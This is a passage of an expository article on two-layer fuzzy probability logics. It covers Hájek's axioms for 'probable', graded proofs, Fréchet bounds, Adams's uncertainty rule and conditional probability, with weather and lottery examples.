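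Their second, "cautious" translation adds a new statement, read as "φ is PROBABLE", for every two-valued proposition φ, and takes the probability of φ as the new statement's truth degree. Hájek and colleagues developed this into a logic in 1995. They compared probability to pressure and temperature, which people often describe vaguely. Just as "The pressure is high" becomes truer as the pressure rises, "Rain is probable" becomes truer as the probability of rain rises. The simplest scale for the second statement is the probability itself, though the English word "probable" may not follow that scale. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026) still starts from this definition.

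### Events inside, belief claims outside

So far, P has stood for both a probability and the words "it is probable that". From here on, P stands only for the words, and μ stands for the probability. So Pφ is a statement, and its truth degree is the number μ(φ).

The formulas come in two layers:

- *Inner formulas* describe events. They consist of letters and the classical connectives, and each is either true or false.
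- *Outer formulas* start from statements of the form Pφ, where φ is an inner formula, and combine them with the Łukasiewicz connectives.

Let r be "The weather station has recorded rain today" and w "The weather station has recorded a gust above 50 km/h today". (The gust threshold avoids the vagueness of "It is windy".) Then r ∧ w is an inner formula, P(r ∧ w) is a belief claim, and Pr → Pw is a compound belief claim. The two arrows look the same, but the one in P(r → w) is classical and the one in Pr → Pw is Łukasiewicz's. The grammar excludes r → Pw, which mixes the layers, and P(Pr), which would express a belief about a belief.

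Baldi, Cintula and Noguera (2020), in *Classical and Fuzzy Two-Layered Modal Logics for Uncertainty*, build a model from a set of possible worlds, a classical evaluation for each world, and a finitely additive measure μ on sets of worlds. Each evaluation makes every inner formula true or false at its world. The measure need not be defined on every set of worlds, but for each inner formula φ it must be defined on the set of worlds where φ is true. The measure of that set is the truth degree of Pφ.

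For rain and wind, four worlds are enough. Berta hasn't seen the station's records, and her degrees of belief are the same as the ones she had about the trains:

| World | r (rain) | w (wind) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | true | true | 0.5 |
| rain only | true | false | 0.2 |
| wind only | false | true | 0.1 |
| neither | false | false | 0.2 |

As with the trains, this gives Pr the degree 0.7, Pw 0.6, P(r ∧ w) 0.5 and P(r ∨ w) 0.8. The inner conditional r → w is false only in the world with rain and no wind, so P(r → w) has degree 0.8.

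In each of the four worlds, r is either true or false, but Pr has the same degree in all of them because it describes the whole distribution. If the actual world is "neither", r is false and Pr still has degree 0.7. This removes Schlick's difficulty that one proposition would be both true and true to degree 0.7.

The collapse proof fails too. It required a function that computes the degree of "φ and ψ" from the degrees of φ and ψ. The Łukasiewicz connectives are such functions, but they apply only outside P, where they give Pr ∧ Pw the degree 0.6 and Pr ⊙ Pw the degree 0.3. No connective computes the degree of P(r ∧ w), because the outer layer treats P(r ∧ w), like Pr, as a simple statement with no parts. Hájek and colleagues stress this difference between "(φ is probable) and (ψ is probable)" and "(φ and ψ) is probable". Their paper represents each Pφ by a new letter, f with the subscript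 φ.

### Four axioms for "probable"

If each Pφ is a new letter, Łukasiewicz logic by itself doesn't relate Pr to P¬r, and someone could give both the degree 0.9. Hájek and colleagues therefore add four groups of axioms to those of the outer logic, all of which must be wholly true:

- *Tautologies:* Pφ, for every axiom φ of classical propositional logic.
- *Conditionals:* P(φ → ψ) → (Pφ → Pψ).
- *Negation:* P¬φ ↔ ¬Pφ.
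- *Additivity:* P(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ [(Pφ → P(φ ∧ ψ)) → Pψ].

The tautology axioms demand full belief in the starting points of classical logic. Full belief in everything that follows from them will come from the conditional axiom. (Baldi and colleagues replace the tautology axioms by a rule, "from φ infer Pφ", with the same effect.)

The conditional axiom resembles modus ponens. It must be wholly true, so μ(φ → ψ) can be at most 1 − μ(φ) + μ(ψ), which means that μ(ψ) must be at least μ(φ) + μ(φ → ψ) − 1. If Berta believes in rain to degree 0.7 and in "if rain, then wind" to degree 0.8, her doubts about them are 0.3 and 0.2. Her doubt about wind can be at most their sum, 0.5, and it is 0.4.

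The negation axiom requires degrees of belief in φ and ¬φ to add up to 1. For example, Berta believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain and to degree 0.3 that it won't.

The additivity axiom looks strange because the familiar law, μ(φ ∨ ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(ψ) − μ(φ ∧ ψ), involves a sum that may exceed 1. Strong disjunction would cut it off. For rain and wind, 0.7 ⊕ 0.6 is 1, and taking away 0.5 leaves 0.5 instead of 0.8. The axiom avoids this by subtracting first. The outer formula (α → β) → γ always has the same value as (α ⊖ β) ⊕ γ, so the right-hand side amounts to

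(Pφ ⊖ P(φ ∧ ψ)) ⊕ Pψ.

The right-hand side is the probability of φ without ψ, plus the probability of ψ. For Berta it is (0.7 ⊖ 0.5) ⊕ 0.6 = 0.2 ⊕ 0.6 = 0.8. In the axiom's own notation, Pr → P(r ∧ w) has the value 1 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.8, and 0.8 → 0.6 has the value 1 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.8. The left-hand side, P(r ∨ w), is also 0.8, so the axiom is wholly true.

Suppose that Clara agrees with Berta about rain, wind and both, but believes to degree 0.9 that the station has recorded at least one of them. Then the two sides of the axiom have the values 0.9 and 0.8, and their equivalence has the value 0.9. Clara's beliefs nearly satisfy the axiom, but no probability has these four values.

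Flaminio and colleagues point out that Gödel logic, whose "and" is the minimum, cannot serve as the outer logic because its connectives cannot express the truncated sum ⊕. When two events exclude each other, the axiom reduces to P(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ Pφ ⊕ Pψ.

Hájek and colleagues show how to use the axioms by proving that Pφ is equivalent to P(φ ∧ ψ) ⊕ P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). Classically, φ is equivalent to (φ ∧ ψ) ∨ (φ ∧ ¬ψ), and the axioms make belief in equivalent events equal. The additivity axiom turns P of this disjunction into

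(P(φ ∧ ψ) → P(false)) → P(φ ∧ ¬ψ),

since the two cases cannot hold together. P(false) has degree 0, and "if α, then something wholly false" is ¬α. What remains is ¬P(φ ∧ ψ) → P(φ ∧ ¬ψ), which is the definition of the strong disjunction. For Berta, rain with wind and rain without wind have degrees 0.5 and 0.2, and Pr has 0.7.

### The axioms fit exactly the probabilities

An evaluation e makes all four groups of axioms wholly true if and only if the function μ(φ) = e(Pφ) is a finitely additive probability, so the axioms rule out every assignment that is not a probability. Hájek and colleagues prove the two directions separately.

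Suppose first that e makes the axioms true. Every classical tautology can be proved from the classical axioms using only modus ponens. These axioms have μ = 1. If χ and χ → φ both have μ = 1, the conditional axiom gives 1 ≤ (1 → μ(φ)) = μ(φ), so μ(φ) = 1. So every tautology has μ = 1.

If φ → ψ is a tautology, then P(φ → ψ) has degree 1, and by the conditional axiom so does Pφ → Pψ, which means that μ(φ) ≤ μ(ψ). Classically equivalent formulas imply each other, so they have the same value of μ. "True" has value 1, and by the negation axiom "false" has value 0.

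Additivity is left. Write

a = μ(φ ∨ ψ), b = μ(φ), c = μ(ψ), d = μ(φ ∧ ψ).

The additivity axiom gives a = (b → d) → c. Because φ ∧ ψ implies φ, d is at most b, and the inner arrow has the value 1 − b + d. The outer arrow has the value 1 − (1 − b + d) + c, provided that this doesn't exceed 1, so we need c ≤ 1 − b + d. To see that this holds, take the tautology ψ → (φ → (φ ∧ ψ)). It yields c ≤ μ(φ → (φ ∧ ψ)), and by the conditional axiom the right-hand side is at most b → d, which is 1 − b + d. Hence

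a = b + c − d.

When φ and ψ exclude each other, d = 0 and a = b + c, as the definition of a probability requires.

For the other direction, start from a probability μ and set e(Pφ) = μ(φ). Tautologies have probability 1, and μ(¬φ) = 1 − μ(φ), so the tautology and negation axioms hold. For the conditional axiom, let s be the probability of φ without ψ and t that of ψ without φ. Then μ(φ → ψ) = 1 − s, while μ(φ) → μ(ψ) is the smaller of 1 and 1 − s + t, which cannot be less than 1 − s. The right-hand side of the additivity axiom is s + μ(ψ), capped at 1. This is the probability of φ ∨ ψ, so the cap never comes into play. ∎

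Different probability distributions satisfy the axioms, including Berta's and that of a colleague who has read the records and gives one world probability 1.

The axioms constrain degrees of belief only through compound events. If all belief claims concern single letters, any pair of numbers for Pr and Pw belongs to some probability, for instance the one that treats rain and wind as independent. Hájek and Harmancová noticed this in 1994 and asked whether one could find axioms for compound events that were complete with respect to probability. The theorem gives half of the answer.

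### Truth constants and graded proofs

The other half concerns proofs. So far a proof can establish that one belief claim is at least as true as another, but not that rain has probability at least 0.7. Jan Pavelka solved this problem for Łukasiewicz logic in 1979, before anyone applied the logic to probability. He added a *truth constant* for every number from 0 to 1, which is a formula that has that number as its value under every evaluation. Hájek later simplified the system by using only rational numbers and called it Rational Pavelka Logic. The formula 0.7 → Pr has the value 1 exactly when Pr has a value of at least 0.7. Papers put a bar over the 0.7 to mark it as a formula, but the bar is omitted here.

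*Bookkeeping axioms* make the constants obey the Łukasiewicz arithmetic. For example, ¬0.4 is equivalent to 0.6, and 0.4 → 0.3 is equivalent to 0.9.

A *graded formula* is a pair (φ, r), with the meaning that φ has at least degree r. Premises can be graded too, so that one can start from (Pr, 0.7). There are two rules:

- *Modus ponens:* from (φ, r) and (φ → ψ, s), infer (ψ, r ⊙ s).
- *Truth constant introduction:* from (φ, s), infer (r → φ, r → s).

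Both rules are sound. For modus ponens, if φ and ψ have the values x and y, then φ → ψ has a value of at most 1 − x + y. So if x is at least r and the value of φ → ψ is at least s, y must be at least r + s − 1. Truth constant introduction is sound because an implication never becomes less true when its consequent becomes truer. This rule also makes a grade part of the formula, since from (Pr, 0.7) one can infer (0.7 → Pr, 1).

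If someone knows only that rain has probability at least 0.7 and wind at least 0.6, a graded proof can show the minimum probability of having both.

| Step | Formula | Degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(r → (w → (r ∧ w))) | 1 | the inner formula is a tautology |
| 2 | Pr → P(w → (r ∧ w)) | 1 | step 1 and the conditional axiom |
| 3 | Pr | 0.7 | premise |
| 4 | P(w → (r ∧ w)) | 0.7 | modus ponens, steps 3 and 2 |
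| 5 | Pw → P(r ∧ w) | 0.7 | step 4 and the conditional axiom |
| 6 | Pw | 0.6 | premise |
| 7 | P(r ∧ w) | 0.3 | modus ponens, steps 6 and 5: 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 |

The same premises yield Pr ∧ Pw to degree 0.6. Under the direct translation, 0.6 was the wrong answer for the probability of "rain and wind". Here the result is a correct statement about two separate probabilities, and the proof above gives the right answer for rain and wind together.

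### The best provable degree

For any set of premises T, the *provability degree* of a formula is the least upper bound of the degrees to which one can prove it from T. Its *truth degree* over T is the greatest lower bound of its values under all the evaluations that satisfy T. By Hájek's version of Pavelka's completeness theorem, the two degrees are always equal. By the representation theorem, the evaluations that satisfy the four groups of axioms are the probabilities. So if T contains these axioms, the provability degree of Pφ is the lowest probability that φ can have given the premises, and no proof can reach a higher degree.

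In the example that lowest probability is 0.3. Someone could give 0.3 to both, 0.4 to rain only, 0.3 to wind only and 0 to neither without violating the premises, so no proof can establish more than 0.3. The upper bound is 1 minus the degree to which P¬φ is provable. The two premises allow rain and wind together to have probability 1. If they instead fix the probabilities at exactly 0.7 and 0.6, P¬(r ∧ w) is provable to degree 0.4, so the probability of both is at most 0.6. The logic can now derive these limits, which Elkan gave for "and". Proving Berta's exact value of 0.5 would require further premises, such as how probable she finds "rain or wind".

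The provability degree of φ from T never exceeds the degree of φ under any evaluation that satisfies T, because both rules are sound. The hard part of the completeness theorem is showing that the provability degree is no lower than the greatest lower bound of those degrees. *Pavelka-style completeness in expansions of Łukasiewicz logic* (Freytes, 2008) gives an algebraic proof. Suppose that φ has at least degree b under every evaluation that satisfies T, but that its provability degree is lower than b. Choose a rational number r strictly between the two. Then r → φ is not provable from T.

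One can now enlarge T so that r → φ remains unprovable and, for any two formulas, the enlarged set proves that one implies the other. If provably equivalent formulas count as one, this arranges all formulas in a line, with φ strictly below the constant r. Freytes then uses an algebraic property of the interval [0,1] to map the line into it so that the connectives keep their meaning and each constant goes to its own number. This map is an evaluation that satisfies T and gives φ at most the value r, which is less than b, contradicting the assumption about b.

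The theorem depends on the continuity of the Łukasiewicz connectives. Suppose there are infinitely many premises, Pr → 1/2, Pr → 1/3, Pr → 1/4 and so on. Only a probability of 0 satisfies them all, so ¬Pr has truth degree 1. But a proof can use only finitely many premises, and if the strictest one it uses is Pr → 1/n, it can prove ¬Pr only to degree 1 − 1/n. No single proof reaches degree 1, but proofs with stricter premises get arbitrarily close to it, so the provability degree is 1.

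With the negation that goes with the product or the minimum, ¬Pr would be 0 whenever Pr is positive, however small. Every finite selection of premises would then allow ¬Pr to be 0, so its provability degree would be 0 even though its truth degree is 1. Hájek and colleagues would have liked to use the implication that goes with the product for conditional probabilities, but they mention the same obstacle there.

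If there are only finitely many premises, one can also do without grades. Cintula and Noguera, in *Two-layer modal logics*, restate a theorem from Hájek's 1998 book: a compound belief claim is provable from finitely many premises exactly when it is wholly true in every finitely additive probability model that satisfies them. The proof treats each Pφ as a propositional letter and the axioms for P as extra premises in ordinary Łukasiewicz logic. There are infinitely many such axioms, but Łukasiewicz logic has this kind of completeness only for finitely many premises. As Flaminio and colleagues explain, the inner formulas are classical, so finitely many letters give only finitely many of them up to equivalence, and it is enough to choose one from each class. With the two letters r and w, there are 16 classes.

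With ten letters there are 2 to the power 1,024 classes, so this method is useful for proofs but impractical for calculation. Deciding whether some probability makes an outer formula wholly true is easier. Flaminio, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2026), in *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework*, note that this problem is NP-complete, like satisfiability in classical propositional logic.

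### Numbers inside the formulas

Graded formulas and truth constants have overlapping uses. In *Rational Pavelka logic*, Haniková (2021) compares plain Łukasiewicz logic, its extension with truth constants, and its extension with both constants and grades. Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000) proved that adding the constants to Łukasiewicz logic does not make any new constant-free formulas provable.

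Recent work mostly drops the grades and writes thresholds as formulas. Berta gives wind probability 0.6, so 0.7 → Pw has the value 0.9. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár read this formula as the imprecise claim that the probability is not much less than 0.7. The precise claim that it is at least 0.7 is Δ(0.7 → Pw), which is wholly false for Berta. Hájek and colleagues, working without Δ in 1995, said they saw no obvious way to express strict bounds. Δ makes this easy, since ¬Δ(Pr → Pw) is wholly true exactly when rain is more probable than wind.

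Flaminio, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko apply these devices to the incomplete weather records of a town. At least 20% of the days were both rainy and cold, and the task is to explain why. Days that were sunny and warm were half as common as days that were rainy or cold, cold days were 1.5 times as common as warm ones, and sunny days were rarer than rainy ones. For "half as common", they double the probability of a sunny and warm day with ⊕ and equate the result with the probability of a rainy or cold day. They also require the original probability to be at most 1/2, because ⊕ caps sums at 1. No formula expresses half of a given value, so for "1.5 times" they introduce an auxiliary event, require that twice its probability equal that of a warm day, and add its probability to that of a warm day.

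Suppose now that 40% of the days were warm, 30% were sunny, and all the sunny days were warm. Then 60% of the days were cold, and 60% were rainy or cold. By additivity, the share of days that were both rainy and cold is 60% plus the share of rainy days minus 60%, which equals the share of rainy days. Rainy days were more common than sunny ones, so this share is more than 30%, which explains the 20% in the records.

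## What do “and”, “or”, “if” and “not” mean between belief claims?

Berta's degrees of belief in rain, in wind and in both are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If "and" joins the two belief claims, the strong conjunction Pr ⊙ Pw has the value 0.3 and the weak conjunction Pr ∧ Pw has the value 0.6. Her 0.5 is the value of P(r ∧ w), where "and" is part of the event. It lies between the other two values, as Elkan's limits for "and" require.

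### The least and the greatest probability of both

Suppose we know only the 0.7 and the 0.6. Let x be the unknown probability of rain and wind together. The other three worlds then have these weights:

- rain only: 0.7 − x
- wind only: 0.6 − x
- neither: x − 0.3

No weight can be negative, so x is at least 0.3 and at most 0.6. Every x in this range gives four permissible weights that add up to 1, so every value from 0.3 to 0.6 can occur. With a and b for the probabilities of φ and ψ, the same calculation gives

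max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ μ(φ ∧ ψ) ≤ min(a, b).

The strong conjunction Pφ ⊙ Pψ is therefore the least probability that "φ and ψ" can have, given the separate degrees of belief in φ and ψ, and the weak conjunction Pφ ∧ Pψ is the greatest. George Boole knew these limits in 1854, but they are named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates them with two broken matches laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. One match is 0.9 long and the other 0.8. Together they measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7, and they can't overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match.

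The probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ or ψ" always add up to a + b, so "or" is most probable when "and" is least probable. The probability of "φ or ψ" is therefore at most min(1, a + b), the value of Pφ ⊕ Pψ, and at least max(a, b), the value of Pφ ∨ Pψ. For rain or wind the limits are 0.7 and 1, and Berta's degree is 0.8.

Often a person can work out only the limits. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022) describes someone in a cellar without a window or a thermometer, who believes to degree 0.7 that it is 26 °C in there and to degree 0.5 that it is raining outside. The two matters aren't entirely independent, and the person can hardly work out a precise degree for "26 °C and raining", but it must lie between 0.2 and 0.5. The degree for "26 °C or raining" must lie between 0.7 and 1.

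Someone who knows how two events are connected can set tighter limits than these. For r and r again, the strong conjunction gives 0.4, a correct but useless lower limit, since "rain and rain" has probability 0.7. (The lower value of a repeated claim makes more sense in terms of betting, the subject of the next section.) Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, prove that the limits can't be improved if the events are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them can be true while the rest are false.

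For n events, the probability that all of them occur is at least 1 minus the sum of the amounts by which their probabilities fall short of 1, or 0 if that is negative. It is at most the smallest of the n probabilities. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) shows that any value between these limits is possible.

It would still be a mistake to use ⊙ to assign probabilities to conjunctions. Suppose rain, wind and fog each have probability 0.5. The strong conjunction then gives every pair probability 0. Any two of these events can be mutually exclusive, but if every pair were, the three events would have a total probability of 1.5, which is impossible. Gilio and Sanfilippo show that one can consistently use either the minimum or the product for all the conjunctions of a family of logically independent events. The product is right if the events are independent.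 The minimum is right if, for instance, a number is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and each event occurs when the number is below its probability. The strong conjunction gives the lowest possible probability for each conjunction taken separately, but the conjunctions can't always all have their lowest probabilities at once.

### Adams's rule for uncertain premises

The *uncertainty* of a proposition is 1 minus its probability. A belief claim Pφ falls short of full truth by the uncertainty of φ, and strong conjunction adds the shortfalls of the two claims it joins. The same sum appears in modus ponens inside P, where the conditional axiom limits the uncertainty of ψ to the sum of the uncertainties of φ and φ → ψ.

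This is a case of the general rule that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. According to Edgington, Ernest Adams was the first to recognise the rule's importance, in the 1960s. She proves it by joining the premises with "and" into a single premise. The conclusion follows from that premise, so it is at least as probable. By the matchbox argument, the uncertainty of "A and B" is at most that of A plus that of B, and repeating this step covers any further premises.

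In her example, a notice says that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. A student meets Bright, who says he isn't lecturing, and infers that Dullard will be. If the student believes both the notice and Bright to degree 0.99, he must believe his conclusion to degree at least 0.98. The same kind of limit applies to arguments whose validity doesn't depend on their logical form. If you believe to degree 0.9 that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and to degree 0.8 that John will get a higher mark than Sue, you must believe to degree at least 0.7 that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if you believe to the same degrees that Mary will beat John at tennis and that John will beat Sue, you can believe to any degree that Mary will beat Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

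Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if an argument needs all its premises, the uncertainty of its conclusion can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If an argument needs 100 premises and each has an uncertainty of 0.01, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as 1, so the premises guarantee nothing about the conclusion.

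An argument can guarantee a higher probability for its conclusion when it doesn't need all of its premises. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say that they are Democrats. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability 0.01. The conclusion "Exactly 629 of them are Democrats" depends on every answer, and the uncertainties add up to 10, so no probability above 0 is guaranteed. The conclusion "At least 600 of them are Democrats" is false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. On average 6.29 of these are wrong, so the probability that 30 or more are wrong is at most 6.29/30, or about 0.21, since otherwise the average would be higher. The conclusion therefore has a probability of at least 0.79, whether or not the errors are independent.

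The strong conjunction of the 629 belief claims has the value 0, so it gives no useful lower limit on the probability of this conclusion. The logic of Hájek and colleagues gives a limit of 0.79, because its provability degrees always equal the lowest probability that the premises allow. Strong conjunction gives the best lower limit on the probability that all the premises are true. When a conclusion can be true even if some premises are false, a higher limit may be provable.

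### A lottery with 100 tickets

Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets with equal chances, and exactly one wins. Each ticket then loses with probability 0.99. Take the claims that ticket 1 probably loses, that ticket 2 probably loses, and so on up to ticket k. Their strong conjunction has the value 1 − k/100, because it adds up the claims' uncertainties of 0.01 each. This is exactly the probability that all k tickets lose. Since only one ticket can win, the probability that one of the k tickets wins is also the sum of their individual chances, k/100.

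Now suppose that someone has one ticket in each of 100 separate lotteries of this kind. Each ticket still loses with probability 0.99, but the draws are independent, so the probability that k tickets all lose is 0.99 to the power k.

| Number of claims | Strong conjunction | All lose, one lottery | All lose, separate lotteries | Weak conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
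| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

The weak conjunction is 0.99 in every row. That is the right value for "Each of these tickets is very likely to lose", which is true of all 100 tickets in a single lottery even though one of them is certain to win. For 100 tickets in separate lotteries, the strong conjunction is a correct lower limit on the probability of losing every time, but it is much lower than that probability. Someone who confused the two would wrongly expect to win something.

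The 0.37 depends on the draws being independent, which logic alone can't establish. Adams and Levine regard such assumptions as inductive. They call a valid inference "deceptively deductive" when logic alone allows its conclusion to be quite improbable and only an assumption of independence justifies the inference.

The lottery is also an old problem for the Lockean thesis, the view that one believes a proposition when its probability is above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, one believes that any nine given tickets will all lose, but not that any ten will. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021), in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, ask how probable each of several propositions must be if one is to believe their conjunction. For 100 propositions and a threshold of 0.9, Adams's rule implies that a probability above 0.999 for each is enough, whatever the connections between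 them. If they are independent, the figure drops only to about 0.99895. Edgington takes the lottery as evidence for degrees of belief, because one needs degrees to explain why combining two beliefs is nearly always harmless and combining a hundred is often wrong.

### Disbelief and having no opinion

"Berta doesn't believe that it rained" can mean that she thinks it stayed dry or that she has no opinion. The formula ¬Pr has only the first meaning, because the negation axiom makes it equivalent to P¬r.

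Someone who has no idea whether it rained, and therefore gives it probability 0.5, makes Pr and ¬Pr equally true. But so does someone who has studied the records of many years and found that it rains on exactly half of such days. No formula about r alone can tell these two people apart, because they have the same probability. (Other measures of belief allow low degrees for both φ and ¬φ, and ¬ then has a different meaning.)

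Δ can express that a person isn't certain. ¬ΔPr is wholly true for Berta, since her degree for rain is below 1. Δ¬Pr is wholly true when rain has probability 0, but then ¬r has probability 1. Δ¬Pr therefore can't express a complete absence of belief in rain without also implying certainty that it stayed dry.

### Three values for "if rain, then wind"

There are also several ways to put "if" together with "probable":

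| Statement | Formula | Value for Berta |
|---|---|---|
| Rain is not much more probable than wind | Pr → Pw | 0.9 |
| It is probable that it was dry or windy | P(r → w) | 0.8 |
| Wind is probable, given rain | μ(r ∧ w) / μ(r) | 0.71 |

The wording for Pr → Pw comes from Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, who use such implications to compare situations. If a robot fetches the right item from a warehouse with probability 0.8 when the light is on and 0.2 when it is off, then "Switching the light off doesn't lower the robot's chances much" has the value 1 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.4.

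Whenever rain has a positive probability, the three values come in the same order, c ≤ P(r → w) ≤ Pr → Pw, where c is the conditional probability of wind given rain. The conditional axiom gives the second inequality. The first holds because P(r → w) is 1 minus the probability of rain without wind, which is (1 − c) · μ(r) and so at most 1 − c.

A conditional between belief claims, a belief in a conditional, and a conditional probability can have very different values. For a fair coin toss, P(heads) → P(tails) is wholly true because heads and tails are equally probable. P(heads → tails) has the value 0.5 because the inner conditional is true only if the coin shows tails. The probability of tails given heads is 0. An arrow between two belief claims compares their degrees of belief and doesn't show whether the events are connected.

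### Why the outer logic has to add

The additivity axiom needs a truncated sum, which neither Gödel logic nor product logic has, and no other formula in either logic can replace it. Squaring every degree of belief leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and keeps the degrees in the same order. Gödel's connectives only compare their inputs and return one of them, or 0 or 1, so the value of every compound formula is squared too, and whatever was wholly true remains wholly true. The same holds in product logic, because the square of a product or quotient is the product or quotient of the squares. But if a fair coin has the degrees 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, squaring gives 0.25 and 0.25, which isn't a probability. Any set of axioms in either logic that allows the first assignment must therefore allow the second.

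In Łukasiewicz logic, if the degrees of belief in heads and tails are both 0.5, squaring them changes the value of P(heads) ⊕ P(tails) from 1 to 0.5. Formulas can also fix an exact probability without truth constants. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár note that n − 1 copies of Pq joined by ⊕ have the same value as ¬Pq exactly when q has probability 1/n. For example, "Ticket 1 wins" has probability 0.01 exactly when 99 copies of P(ticket 1 wins), joined by ⊕, have the same value as ¬P(ticket 1 wins).

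Gödel logic might still be the better choice for people who don't have numerical degrees of belief, and Bílková and colleagues think that most of us rarely have them. If Paula and Quinn both claim a stray dog, it would be bizarre to say that you are 65% confident that the dog is Paula's, but normal to trust Paula more than Quinn. If p stands for "The dog is Paula's alone" and q for "The dog is Quinn's alone", this strict comparison is written ¬Δ(Pp → Pq). Bílková and colleagues argue that people who can't put a value on their certainty can't meaningfully add such values either, so a logic for them shouldn't define sums. Gödel logic is also complete for infinite sets of premises, while Łukasiewicz logic without grades is complete only for finite ones.

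Comparisons alone can capture something of additivity. Suppose two equally long lists of events are such that every possible world belongs to as many events on one list as on the other. The probabilities on the two lists then have the same sum. So if every event on the first list except the last is at most as probable as its counterpart on the second, the last must be at least as probable as its counterpart. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved in 1959 that an ordering of finitely many events agrees with some probability exactly when it satisfies all conditions of this kind and a few obvious ones. Bílková and colleagues turn these conditions into axioms for the Gödel logic.

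Gödel logic does not capture how far apart the degrees are, which matters a lot in an example from Edgington. A flight can arrive on time, arrive with a serious delay, or crash. One traveller's degrees of belief in these outcomes are 0.97, 0.0299 and 0.0001, and another's are 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19. The two agree on every comparison, including those between compound events such as "delay or crash" and "on time", so the same formulas of Gödel logic are wholly true for both. But only the first traveller would board the plane. In Łukasiewicz logic, "An arrival on time is not much more probable than a crash" has the value 0.03 for the first traveller and 0.68 for the second.

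Edgington admits that real degrees of belief are seldom precise, but defends the numbers as a useful idealisation because we do judge that one thing is much more likely than another. This seems right, and it favours Łukasiewicz logic for anyone whose beliefs are supposed to guide decisions. Łukasiewicz logic with Δ can still make all the comparisons that Gödel logic can, because Δ(x → y) has the same value in both.

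### Products, independence and conditional probability

Rain and wind are independent if P(r ∧ w) has the same value as the product of Pr and Pw. Łukasiewicz logic can express sums but not products, so Hájek and colleagues suggested in 1995 adding the product as a further conjunction, written · here. For Berta, P(r ∧ w) is 0.5 and Pr · Pw is 0.42, so the formula P(r ∧ w) ↔ (Pr · Pw) has the value 0.92, and rain and wind are nearly independent in her view. The Δ of this formula has the value 0 because the two sides aren't exactly equal. Hájek and colleagues also give a formula for independence under a condition. For example, rain and wind are independent given that it is winter if P(rain, wind and winter) · P(winter) has the same value as P(rain and winter) · P(wind and winter).

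The product also lets the logic express claims about conditional probability. "Given rain, wind has probability at least 0.7" becomes (0.7 · Pr) → P(r ∧ w), which is wholly true for Berta because 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49 is less than 0.5, her probability for rain and wind together. Since the product is continuous, Hájek and colleagues can extend their completeness theorem to the logic with the product. The formula expresses the conditional claim only if rain has a positive probability, because otherwise the left-hand side is 0 and the formula is wholly true for any threshold.

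A formula whose value is the conditional probability needs division. The residuum of the product t-norm provides it, since x ⇒ y is y/x when x > y. Flaminio and Godo, in *A fuzzy probability logic for compound conditionals*, describe a logic called ŁΠ that has the Łukasiewicz connectives together with the product and its residuum. In it, Pr ⇒ P(r ∧ w) has the value 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 for Berta. Probability 0 is a problem here too, because 0 ⇒ 0 = 1. If rain has probability 0, "wind, given rain" and "no wind, given rain" both have the value 1. The residuum's jump at 0 also prevents graded proofs from always reaching the truth degree.

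Adding a constant for ½ yields the logic ŁΠ½, which Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár use. No other constant is needed to define every rational number between 0 and 1. For example, ½ · ½ is ¼, its negation is ¾, and ¾ ⇒ ¼ is ⅓. They choose this logic because it can express independence. They mention a result by Tommaso Flaminio that a less expressive logic is enough for conditional probability alone, namely Łukasiewicz logic with Δ and connectives that divide a value by a whole number. This is plausible, because "at least 0.7 times the probability of rain" only multiplies an unknown probability by a known number, while expressing independence requires multiplying two unknown probabilities.

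Flaminio and Godo instead put the conditional inside P. They treat "wind, given rain" as a two-valued event, written (w | r), and allow any condition that isn't a contradiction. Such an event is true or false of a sequence of worlds instead of a single world. (w | r) is true of a sequence if the first rainy world in it is also windy. If we draw Berta's four worlds one after another, without putting any back and with chances in proportion to their weights, the first rainy world is either "both" or "rain only", with odds of 5 to 2. So (w | r) has probability 5/7, or 0.71 again. Flaminio and Godo prove that P(w | r) is equivalent to Pr ⇒ P(r ∧ w) whenever rain has a positive probability.

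One can then ask for the probability of "wind given rain, and fog given no wind", which no quotient of two probabilities directly represents. The inner "and" joins two conditional events, and the outer connectives still join only belief claims about them. Gilio and Sanfilippo define such conjunctions by another method and find the same limits as for conjunctions of ordinary events. If the two conditionals have probabilities 0.71 and 0.6, their conjunction has a value between 0.31 and 0.6.

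## Can betting explain the Łukasiewicz connectives?

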